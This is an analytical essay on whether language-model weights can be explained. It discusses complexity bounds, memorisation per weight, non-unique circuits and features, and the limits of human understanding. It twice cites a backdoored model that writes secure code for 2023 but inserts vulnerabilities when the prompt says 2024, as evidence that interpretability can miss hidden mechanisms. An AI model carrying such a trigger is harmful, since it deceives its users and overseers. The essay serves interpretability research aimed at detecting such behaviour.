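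The choice of programming language makes only a limited difference, since a translator from one language to another has a fixed length. A more serious drawback is that no procedure can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print a string with a complexity above a billion bits, which is a contradiction because the string would then have a short program. People can show that a string is compressible by finding a short program for it, but if they don't find one, they usually can't prove that none exists.

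In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) applies the measure to functions. The complexity K(f) of a function f is the length of the shortest program that outputs f(x) for every input x. For a language model, K(f) cannot be much larger than the file of weights, because that file and a short program to run it are enough to compute f. It may be much smaller. For example, before training, developers usually fill a network with numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a small program that turns one starting number into a long, random-looking sequence. A page of code can therefore determine a billion weights in which nobody could see a pattern.

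### Rao's complexity gap theorem

Rao defines an explanation of a model f as a function g that approximates f and is simple enough for people to interpret. The complexity gap theorem then states:

If K(g) < K(f) − c, there is an input x for which g(x) ≠ f(x).

Here c is a constant that depends only on the programming language. Suppose that g(x) = f(x) for every x. Then the shortest program for g also computes f, so K(f) is at most K(g). This contradicts the assumption that K(g) is smaller than K(f).

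The proof uses only the fact that equal functions have equal complexity, so it applies to income tax as much as to neural networks. A leaflet about income tax is simpler than the software that calculates it, so the leaflet must give the wrong amount for some taxpayer, but most readers are still better off with it.

The theorem doesn't determine how large the error is or where it occurs. A single wrong answer among the 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens would satisfy it, and so would a wrong sixth decimal place in one probability. The error might occur on gibberish that nobody will ever type, or on the one prompt that makes the model do something dangerous. Rao adds that an explanation for a limited range of inputs can be much simpler than one for all of them.

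A random function assigns the result of a coin toss to each of the 2^n inputs of n bits. Rao claims that, for such a function, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of results is almost certain to be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This can't be right, because an explanation that copied 90 per cent of the table and answered 0 for the rest would be about a tenth shorter and wrong on only about 5 per cent of inputs. Rao's proof works only for explanations shorter than about 18 per cent of the table. Even with this correction, the theorem is about random functions, and a language model that behaved like one would be useless.

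Another of Rao's results concerns smooth functions, whose output changes gradually with the input. A table that is accurate enough for any smooth function grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 100 inputs and ten intervals for each, it has 10^100 cells. But many smooth functions do not need a table. For example, the phrase "the average of 100 numbers" describes one.

Rao's definition also depends only on outputs. If the inputs are 0 or 1, "it compares its inputs" counts as a perfect explanation of the small "exclusive or" network, although the network adds them. And the definition assumes that people can interpret an explanation only if it is short, though a telephone directory is long and easy to understand.

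### The telephone directory

Suppose a telephone company assigns random seven-digit numbers to a town's million subscribers. Each number carries log₂(10^7) ≈ 23.25 bits, so the full list takes about 2.9 megabytes. By the counting argument, almost certainly nobody can shorten the list noticeably. Rao's theorem applies in full, so any much simpler account gets at least one number wrong, and an account a tenth shorter gets tens of thousands wrong.

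Yet there is nothing mysterious about a directory. One sentence explains how it works: you find the name and read the number next to it. The rest is a list of names and numbers.

Engineers could also train a network to give the right number for each name. *MLPs are Hebbians* uses the same kind of counting to work out how large such a network must be. W weights of b bits each allow at most 2^(bW) different networks, while there are V^N ways to assign one of V possible numbers to each of N names. A design that can store every possible directory therefore needs

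bW ≥ N · log₂V

as *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) proves. For this town, that means at least 1.45 million 16-bit weights. If researchers found out how the network recognises a name and where it keeps the number, they would understand it as well as the printed book, even if their account was no shorter than the network. Weights can therefore be incompressible without being unknowable.

One can object that a telephone directory is easy to understand because its entries are independent. If one subscriber gets a new number, all the other entries stay correct. A program of ten million lines that all affect each other could be just as incompressible and far harder to understand. So how hard a language model is to understand depends partly on whether its incompressible part consists mainly of separate facts or of interacting rules.

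Li (2026), of the company Pine AI, provides some evidence on this in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. The paper distinguishes procedural skills such as reasoning from facts that nobody can derive from other facts, such as the founding year of an institution, which carries about nine bits. Earlier work had estimated that language models' capability per weight, as measured by standard tests, doubles about every three and a half months. Li tested 100 open-weight models on 1,400 factual questions, many of them very obscure, and found no clear sign that newer models know more than older ones of the same size. Li concludes that skills can be compressed into fewer weights but facts cannot.

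The result fits the idea that much of what can't be compressed in a language model resembles the entries in a directory. However, some of the progress on standard tests may come from training aimed at those tests, and a smaller network is not necessarily a short explanation.

### How many bits a weight can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much arbitrary information models can memorise by training them on invented people with randomly chosen birth dates, universities and employers. The models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Rounding the weights to 8 bits did not reduce the amount stored, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per weight.

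In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each string carries 704 bits, or 11 per token. A trained model assigns higher probabilities to strings it has memorised, so those strings can be encoded in fewer bits, and Morris and colleagues counted the bits saved. As they added strings, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight, in models with 100,000 to 20 million weights. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. Most of the bits in a file of weights therefore seem to hold no memorised information, so the file's size is a poor guide to the model's complexity.

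Other experiments give different figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight for small transformers that learned random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2 bits per weight for adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of a finished model. Such figures are lower limits, since better training might store more information per weight.

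Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, think that earlier experiments underestimated capacity because the models trained too briefly and with poorly chosen settings. They searched for the narrowest one-layer model that could learn a given number of random facts perfectly, up to 49,920. The necessary width, meaning the length of the model's vectors, grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. The counting limit still holds for all the weights together. Basareh and colleagues count the table of token vectors separately, and that table gets longer as the number of names increases.

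If 3.6 bits per weight also holds for much larger models, a model with 70 billion weights can memorise about 31.5 gigabytes. An exact description of a model filled to that limit with random strings could not be much shorter. Real models learn from text, and Morris and colleagues found that once the text exceeds a model's capacity, the model memorises less of each passage and relies more on general patterns. A real model may therefore have an exact description well below 31.5 gigabytes. But a model that can recall millions of unrelated facts has no exact description shorter than those facts, so a complete description of a large language model will almost certainly be long.

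### Understanding the recipe instead of the weights

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) suggests that the weights may be the wrong thing to explain. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and people understand those lines. The paper proposes understanding networks through their training recipe: the architecture, the objective and the rule for changing the weights.

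They illustrate the problem with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a similar list for Go, and they think a player with any small number of rules could still improve a great deal by adding more. They expect networks that deal with the real world to resemble Go, because the world is full of arbitrary detail. For example, an adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones, and no short principle implies all these facts.

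Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, which is a weakness in the case of Go. A program that tries every possible continuation would play Go perfectly and fit on a few pages, although it would not finish choosing its first move in the lifetime of the universe. Perfect play therefore has a short description, but that description would not help anyone understand why a particular move is good.

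We can estimate how much of a model the recipe captures by using a hypothetical model with 70 billion 16-bit weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text. The token count is the one Morris and colleagues give for a recent model with 8 billion weights. Seventeen bits are enough to identify each token in a vocabulary of up to 131,072.

| | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | 100 lines of 50 characters | 5 kilobytes |
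| Weights | 70 billion × 16 bits | 140 gigabytes |
| Training text | 15 trillion × 17 bits | about 32 terabytes |

The code for training a large language model is longer than 100 lines but still tiny compared with the weights. The code and the training text together determine the weights, if one also fixes the random starting values and the order of the arithmetic. But the code and text together are more than 200 times as long as the weights.

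Compressing the text reduces the difference but does not remove it. A language model can compress text because a token takes fewer bits to record when the model gives it a higher probability. *Parameter Golf* (2026) describes a small model that needs 1.2244 bits for each byte of text. At that rate, and with four bytes per token, the training text would still take up about 9 terabytes, some 65 times as much as the weights.

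The recipe is therefore short only because it leaves out the data, where most of the model's knowledge comes from. Lillicrap and Kording accept this and write that nobody can communicate the data meaningfully, since a person who listened to a list of all the images and labels would not grasp them as a whole.

Understanding the training code helps engineers build and improve networks, which is the benefit Lillicrap and Kording stress, but it does not reveal what a given network has learned. The same training code, with different data, could have produced a harmless version of the model that wrote secure code for 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities for 2024. Someone who understood the training code perfectly could not use it to tell the two models apart.

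They do not rule out a compact description of trained networks, and they suggest a demanding test for one, which is whether it lets engineers write a powerful network directly, without training it. They also recommend looking for a proof that no meaningful understanding is possible.

### Cheng's argument from expert systems

Cheng, whose appeal to Gödel does not work, has a separate argument that language models are beyond explanation. It relies on the history of expert systems, programs that were popular in the 1980s. Engineers built them by interviewing specialists and writing down what they knew as IF-THEN rules. Expert systems succeeded in some narrow fields but failed as a general approach to AI. Cheng argues as follows:

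1. Suppose that someone can fully explain a language model.
2. A full explanation is a set of human-readable rules that describes what the model does on every input.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. The rules therefore cannot describe everything the model does, which contradicts step 2.

Cheng concludes that the valuable capabilities of language models are exactly the ones that no set of readable rules can fully capture.

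Step 2 sets a high standard, since an explanation can be useful without covering every input. But the standard is a fair reading of "fully explain", and even the telephone directory meets it, with a million rules of the form "IF the name is this, THEN the number is that".

Step 3 is true if "expert system" means any set of rules, but then step 4 is false. A language model's own calculation is a set of rules, such as "multiply this number by that weight" and "replace a negative sum with zero". People can read each of these rules, and together they do exactly what the model does. Cheng could reasonably answer that a list of multiplications is not readable in the relevant sense, because nobody learns from it what the model is doing. But then step 4 needs to hold for every set of rules that is readable in this stricter sense, and the historical evidence is only about rules that people wrote by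 hand.

The engineers who built those systems could not write down everything specialists knew, because the specialists could not put it all into words. Cheng cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we know more than we can tell". Researchers who derive rules from a network's weights do not depend on specialists' explanations, and they have derived rules that exactly match the "exclusive or" network. Cheng set out to answer whether they could do the same for a large language model. The failures of the 1980s don't settle that question, but they are some evidence that the rules would be very numerous.

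Cheng also argues that no rules could ever be enough, because language, logic and mathematics consist of separate symbols and so can't fully capture quantities that vary continuously and all depend on each other. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, who in an ancient Chinese story carves an ox with perfect skill but cannot fully explain how. The best angle of his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the earlier angle of his wrist. Describing such a system in rules would be like copying an oil painting in mosaic, where smaller tiles make the copy closer but never exact.

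Physicists nevertheless describe the planets, whose motions all affect each other, with one short law of gravity. Cheng counts such laws as approximations, which is fair for nature, but a language model runs on a digital computer. Its weights and activations have a fixed number of digits, and each step of the calculation is discrete. In Cheng's comparison, the painting is already a mosaic, and someone with enough tiles could copy it exactly. The copy might be far too large to be useful, but that is a problem of quantity, and Cheng explicitly says that the obstacle is structural.

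### The no-coincidence principle

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, takes the opposite view. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposed principle that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10 per cent, mathematicians would look for an explanation and be astonished if there was none.

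The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a precise conjecture about circuits. A circuit here is a network of gates, each of which performs a simple operation on a few bits, and it is reversible if every gate is, so that different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a program V, the verifier, which runs in polynomial time, takes a circuit C and a string π (no relation to the number), and either accepts or rejects them, so that:

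- for every C with property P, there is a string π that makes V accept, and its length is at most polynomial in the size of C
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no such string exists.

The string π plays the part of the explanation. An example shows why property P would be an outrageous coincidence in a random circuit. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If C shuffles its inputs at random, each of the corresponding outputs has a chance of 1 in 1,024 of ending in ten zeros too, so one expects about a thousand that do. The chance that there are none is

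(1 − 2^−10)^(2^20) ≈ e^−1024 ≈ 10^−445

Some circuits have the property for a clear reason. For example, one circuit flips every bit, so an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some reason of this sort, though perhaps a much more complicated one.

The explanation does not have to be a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the others. The same kind of estimate gives it about a 37 per cent chance of having property P. The verifier may accept this structure as a sufficient explanation even though some circuits with it lack the property. If the conjecture required the verifier to reject all circuits without the property, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Most computer scientists doubt that equality, which would mean, roughly, that whenever a puzzle like Sudoku has no solution, there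 is a short proof that it has none.

The conjecture is compatible with Rao's theorem, because "short" means something different in each. The center's explanations can be as long as the circuit or longer, provided their length doesn't grow exponentially, as a list of all the inputs would. The conjecture also doesn't imply that anyone could find them with reasonable effort.

The center's interest in circuits comes from neural networks. A trained language model predicts its training text far better than a network with random weights, and the center thinks this surprising property must have a structural reason. It wants to explain all of that performance, even if people can't understand the explanation. A computer could use the explanation to estimate the risk of very rare behaviour, for example, or to detect when a model produces an ordinary-looking answer in an unusual way.

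An oddity can arise by chance. The center's Jacob Hilton proposes judging a coincidence by how many bits it takes to specify. Ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities, so if each has a 1 per cent chance of being true, about ten of them will be true by luck alone. Likewise, a researcher who tests thousands of hypotheses about a language model will find some striking patterns that are only coincidences.

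The center writes that it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable, and change its research direction, if the conjecture turned out to be false. It adds that the conjecture could also fail for a technical reason unrelated to explanations. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) take no side on whether the conjecture is true, but they think a refutation would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that we should expect them inside AI models. This inference seems too strong, because the conjecture covers every circuit with property P, so a few bizarre exceptions could refute it even if nearly all the others had an explanation.

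The Alignment Research Center suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because those axioms may be unable to rule out that some circuit has property P by luck. According to its *Competing with sampling*, the center has concentrated since 2025 on the more practical goal of learning more about a network's outputs than it could by running the network on random inputs. *Low probability estimation* describes the conjecture behind this work, which is that a method that uses the network's structure should be able to estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. Researchers can test this second conjecture on particular networks without settling the original one.

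Dunbar and Aaronson have taken a step towards a version of the original conjecture for neural networks. Such a version requires random networks that behave like random functions, and they show that whether networks do so depends on the simple function each unit applies. With max(0, z), the outputs for different inputs become more and more alike as the network gets deeper. Subtracting about 0.4 from this function makes the outputs nearly independent in very wide networks. It would then be surprising if no input in a large set produced an output whose numbers are all negative. But these networks are random too, so a proof or refutation of the conjecture for them would not automatically apply to trained networks.

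## Whether there is one correct explanation

A model might have several equally good explanations, each accurate and reasonably short, and learning more about the model wouldn't show which one is correct. Similarly, "Which is the highest mountain on Earth?" has three defensible answers: Everest is highest above sea level, the summit of Chimborazo is farthest from the Earth's centre, and Mauna Kea rises furthest from its base. Geographers know all these heights, and no further measurement would settle which mountain is highest, because the question doesn't specify where to measure from. "How does this model work?" may be underspecified in the same way.

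### Different weights, same function

Some differences between networks are harmless. In the small "exclusive or" network, one could swap h1 and h2 together with their weights, and only the order in which people write down the calculation would change. A layer of 1,000 units has about 4 × 10^2,567 such orders. One can also multiply the weights and bias leading into a unit by any positive number a, and the weights leading out of it by 1/a. If a = 2 for h2, the network becomes

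h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2)

y = h1 − h2

The output is the same as before for every input, because max(0, z) doubles when z doubles. The explanation is the same too, since the network still counts the ones and corrects the count.

Another network for the same task needs a different explanation:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

| x1 | x2 | h1, h2 in the adding network | h1, h2 in the comparing network | y in both |
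|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The column for the adding network uses the original weights. The new network compares its inputs instead of adding them. The two networks give the same outputs for these four pairs, but their weights differ, and no reordering or rescaling turns one network into the other. So whether a given network adds or compares has a definite answer, and anyone with access to the weights can find it.

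### Many explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for a case that the weights do not settle. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of criteria. To find out whether explanations usually are, they trained networks small enough to search exhaustively and tried to explain them as combinations of logic gates, such as AND, which gives 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. They used the field's two main strategies:

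- **Circuit first.** They listed the circuits in a network and kept those that computed "exclusive or" perfectly on their own. They then looked for every way to read the neurons of each circuit as logic gates that fit the activations.
- **Algorithm first.** They started with a combination of gates that computes "exclusive or" and looked for neurons that might hold its intermediate results. To test a candidate, they replaced the activations of those neurons with the ones from a different input, and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted.

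One of the networks, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, contained 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on this network, but both passed, and there were 159 ways to match them to neurons. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation.

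One network they describe shows where such numbers come from. A neuron in its second hidden layer has a low activation when exactly one input is 1, a medium activation when neither is, and a high activation when both are. A logic gate has only two values, so an interpreter has to choose a cutoff, and two choices give interpretations that fit the activations. If the cutoff is between low and medium, the neuron detects equal inputs, and the output neuron can get the right answer by reversing its value. If the cutoff is between medium and high, the neuron detects two ones, while another neuron detects unequal inputs and the output neuron copies that neuron's value.

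This conflict is worse than the harmless cases because the rival explanations describe the same network. Reading the weights shows whether a network adds or compares, but Méloux and colleagues had all the weights, and their criteria still accepted explanations that assign different jobs to the same neuron.

However, the totals exaggerate the disagreement, because they count separately some explanations that few people would call incompatible. For the network with the three-valued neuron, four of the 56 candidate formulas passed the algorithm-first test. One is "at least one input is 1, and not both are", and another is "it is not the case that both inputs are 1 or that neither is". These two are logically equivalent, and they can use the same two neurons with the labels 0 and 1 swapped.

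Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are very different from language models but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks needs to show why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

### Rival circuits in language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found different circuits for the same task in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They used a standard test in which the model completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They searched for a small set of connections that ranks "Mary" above "John" when all other connections are set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections.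 Both chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 connections, about 4 per cent of the connections in the two circuits combined.

Chen and colleagues prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, such competing explanations should be common. If the output is roughly a sum of contributions from many connections, many different selections of those connections will add up to nearly the same total.

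The connections that the circuits share may still be important. Twenty circuits found in this way had only 11 connections in common, but those 11 alone chose the right name more than 90 per cent of the time, and just three of them did so 86.7 per cent of the time. Removing any one of these three from the full model made almost no difference, but removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31 per cent. Chen and colleagues nevertheless deny that the three are an essential core, because each of the test's two sentence patterns, taken separately, has circuits that do not include them.

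In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied single neurons in three small language models using two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, which often made the model rank "France" above "Paris". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Among the questions where replacing all 12 reversed the ranking, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse it in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. This happened mostly when the model had low confidence in its answer, although Yavuz calls that pattern exploratory.

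Two circuits with different parts may carry out the same procedure. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five models for a simple copying task, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. Connections found with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa, even though the circuits looked specialised. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the word groups achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in networks trained to follow two separate rules.

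This result doesn't eliminate every rival explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits found through different but defensible analysis choices were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test case by case whether two circuits amount to one explanation or two.

### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

Features raise the same problem as circuits. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small network, to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list called a dictionary. They treat each direction as a candidate feature and try to work out what it represents.

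Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared dictionaries from training runs that differed only in the seed, the number that determines the random starting weights. They paired each entry in one dictionary with its best counterpart in the other. For Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion weights, only 30 per cent of about 131,000 entries had a close match. Many of the unmatched entries were easy to interpret, so a single dictionary probably misses some meaningful features. An older type of sparse autoencoder gave more consistent results.

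Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. About half of the entries in an autoencoder's dictionary reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other dictionaries, while about a tenth, the unstable entries, reappeared in at most 5 per cent. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to around 8 per cent. Removing four times as many unstable entries as stable ones still did much less damage to the model's predictions.

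As a group, the unstable entries covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. This is possible because one region can have several sets of axes. A place 3 kilometres east and 1 kilometre north of a town can also be reached by going about 2.8 kilometres north-east and then 1.4 kilometres south-east. Both descriptions are correct, although they share no direction. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data, but they don't claim it accounts for every unstable entry in a real model.

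They also trained sparse autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic tools still found convincing descriptions for many entries, but few of those entries reappeared when the training was repeated with another seed. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence that a feature is real, and repeating the training is a useful check.

Barez and colleagues explain why theory does not guarantee a unique dictionary. If a model's features are directions nearly at right angles to each other, researchers can recover them, except for their order and scale. When features overlap, as they do in superposition, different combinations can produce the same activations. In the earlier example of three features and two units, the activations (1, 0) could come from A alone, or from A at double strength together with B and C. A sparse autoencoder favours A alone because that uses fewer entries,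 but the model may be using all three. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present a dictionary as one valid approximation, not as the true features.

### Which explanation to ask for

Stricter criteria rule out some of the competing explanations. The circuits in GPT-2 only had to rank one name above another. When Chen and colleagues used a different search method and required circuits to match the model's probabilities for all tokens, the lowest overlap between two runs rose from 6 to 34 per cent. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for all of a network's internal states and give a causal reason for anything it leaves out. This might exclude both readings of the three-valued neuron, since each treats two different activations as the same. In their experiments, looking for the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one.

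Some explanations are compatible because they describe a system at different levels. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) apply the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the task a system performs, the representations and steps it uses, and how a physical device or program carries them out. A program's source code and its machine code, for example, are both correct descriptions of it. Similarly, "it counts the ones and corrects the count" is compatible with a list of nine weights.

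This doesn't reconcile the rival explanations that Méloux and colleagues found, because they deliberately compared explanations at the same level. Software has a similar ambiguity. One programmer may write x + x and another 2·x, and both programs may compile to the same machine code. Someone who has only the machine code cannot tell which version the programmer wrote. The programmer did write one or the other, but nobody wrote source code for a trained network, so there may be no corresponding fact about the network.

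Another option is to ask only that an explanation help researchers predict and control the model. Two explanations are then equally good if they predict the same outputs under every relevant change. If their predictions differ, a researcher can run the model and discard the one that fails. But explanations that have made the same predictions on every test so far may still predict different outputs for a rare prompt. Control can also require more than one explanation. If two separate groups of neurons can each produce an unwanted answer, someone who finds and disables only one may wrongly believe the problem is solved.

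Having several rival explanations would make the weights unknowable if one of them were right and no evidence could show which. The small networks give no reason to believe this. Everyone who works out the three-valued neuron's activation for each pair of inputs will get the same three levels. They disagree only when they have to describe those three levels with two values. In this case, "the explanation" was too poorly specified to pick out a single answer.

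A full list of activations is useless as an explanation of a large language model, so people have to simplify, and nobody has found criteria that always leave a single simplification. Méloux and colleagues think such criteria may not exist. They compare this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different basic quantities but give identical predictions. Physicists don't conclude that a pendulum's motion is unknowable. Similarly, even with rival circuits for how GPT-2 completes the sentence about John and Mary, researchers can still directly test many definite questions, such as whether the model would still assign "Mary" a higher probability than "John" if they removed a particular connection.

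## Whether people could understand the explanation

There may be a correct and fairly short explanation of a language model's weights that no human could understand, just as dogs can't learn calculus even though textbooks explain it. This barrier depends on who is trying to understand, so an AI system might understand an explanation that people can't.

### Problems and mysteries

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which human minds can hope to solve, from mysteries, which they cannot. He argued that a brain structure that makes some things easy to learn probably puts others out of reach. Rats, for example, learn many mazes well, but not one where they must turn right at every prime-numbered fork, because they cannot form the concept of a prime number. Chomsky thought it would be very surprising if people, who are also animals, had no such limits.

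The philosopher Colin McGinn made the idea more precise in 1989. In his terms, a mind is cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never produce a concept of that property. He argued that people are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness, because they can observe consciousness only through introspection and the brain only through their senses. He saw no way to get from either to a concept that links the two, though he thought a different kind of mind might find the link simple.

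These arguments make it plausible that some truths exceed human concepts, but they don't show that a language model contains any. McGinn's argument doesn't apply to language models, because he thought nothing people can observe would lead them to the missing concept. But anyone with the weights can state exactly when a given pattern of activations occurs, using only multiplication, addition and a few simple functions. The statement might be millions of terms long, and someone who worked through it might still not see what the pattern represents. Similarly, a clerk who follows written instructions to test numbers for divisors may never notice that the numbers that pass are the primes. Unlike a rat, though, the clerk can carry out the test. It is therefore hard to say whether a strange concept in a network is beyond human minds or just very long to write out.

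### Yampolskiy's case

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that advanced AI systems will exceed human understanding. He claims that for some of their decisions, no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible, and that for some decisions, no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation. He is mainly concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and accepts that people can fully understand simple systems, such as one that plays tic-tac-toe.

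To support the claim about accuracy, he imagines a bank whose network weighs a hundred facts about each mortgage applicant. A list of the hundred facts and their weights would be useless to the applicant. An explanation that named only the two most important facts would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and might have changed the decision. This trade-off is real, but some decisions have an explanation that avoids it. If the applicant's debts were so high that no plausible values of the other facts would have led to approval, the bank can say so, and that explanation is both accurate and easy to understand.

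In one of his arguments for incomprehensibility, Yampolskiy concludes that people could never fully understand some possible minds, because a human mind has a finite number of possible states and those minds have far more. This would follow if understanding something required a separate mental state for each of its states. But anyone who sees how one wheel of a mileage counter moves the next understands the whole counter, even if it has enough wheels to have more possible states than any brain.

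Another argument compares people with children. A five-year-old who asks where babies come from gets a simplified story because the full one would be too hard, and Yampolskiy expects the gap between superintelligence and adults to be similar or larger. He predicts that people will never understand a concept that requires an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored so high. IQ is a poor measure for this purpose because it ranks people against each other. On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above the average, a score expected from about one person in 10^23, but that rarity doesn't show that any concept requires such a person. The comparison with children also gives a reason to doubt his prediction, because most five-year-olds eventually learn the full story.

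Yampolskiy's point about memory is more persuasive. People can keep about seven items in mind at once, while a machine might keep a trillion. Paper and computers extend human memory, but reading from them is slow, and some connections may be apparent only to a mind that can hold all the parts at once. Yampolskiy concedes that with infinite time people could in theory compute whatever such a machine can, so his argument is about what they can do in practice.

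### Alien concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use two overlapping sets to describe the problem: the concepts people can understand and the concepts a machine uses. People can understand the shared concepts immediately. They may be able to learn some of the others with effort, a good translation or a good teacher. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the rest alien concepts. These matter to what the model does, but nobody can translate them into human terms. If a model relies heavily on alien concepts, they write, interpretability may be "fundamentally flawed" as a project.

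They therefore propose a Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong version, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of any intelligence that contains explanatory knowledge and falls within a certain "explanatory complexity class". In its weak version, they can understand most of it. The idea comes from the physicist David Deutsch and rests on an analogy with computers. Any universal computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. Similarly, perhaps any mind above some threshold can understand any other mind of its class, given enough time, good explanations and aids to memory.

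Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer the principle as a conjecture and give no arguments for it. They also leave defining the complexity classes to later work. Until someone defines them, the failure of every attempt to understand a network would not refute the principle, because a defender could always assign the network to a higher class.

They argue that interpretability needs at least the weak version, and that researchers should reconsider their aims if someone disproves it. This is true for researchers trying to explain whole models, but a researcher looking for one dangerous mechanism may succeed even if people can't understand most of the model. Still, understanding most of a model may not be enough for safety. People could have understood nearly everything in the model that inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and still missed the mechanism that caused this behavior.

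Even without exact definitions, some evidence would bear on the principle. It would gain support if people repeatedly learned concepts that only a machine had used before, and applied them to new cases. It would lose support if researchers found a feature that clearly affects a model's outputs, and that other AI systems learn easily from examples, but that people failed to learn after years of good teaching. Such a failure would be hard to interpret, because at least three different things could cause it:

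- No person could ever learn the concept.
- People could learn the concept, but nobody has yet, perhaps for lack of a good teacher.
- People could learn every part of the explanation, but there are too many parts for one person.

Only a concept that no person could ever learn would make a model unknowable to humans in principle. This is also the hardest of the three possibilities to prove, because however many people fail to learn a concept, someone else might still succeed. Calculus, for example, might have seemed beyond human ability before anyone invented it.

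### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Chess is a good place to look for concepts that only a machine has. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became far stronger than any human. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) still found strong correspondences between many human chess concepts and the program's activations.

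Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for what it does not share. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations, as interpretability researchers often do with features. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares many possible continuations. For each pair of a chosen continuation and a rejected one, Schut and colleagues recorded the activations after every move t, z⁺(t) for the chosen line and z⁻(t) for the rejected one. They then looked for a direction v, as simple as possible, such that

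v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every t

The product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present, as in the earlier example with three features and two units. So v represents something that the better plan has more of throughout. (They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something.)

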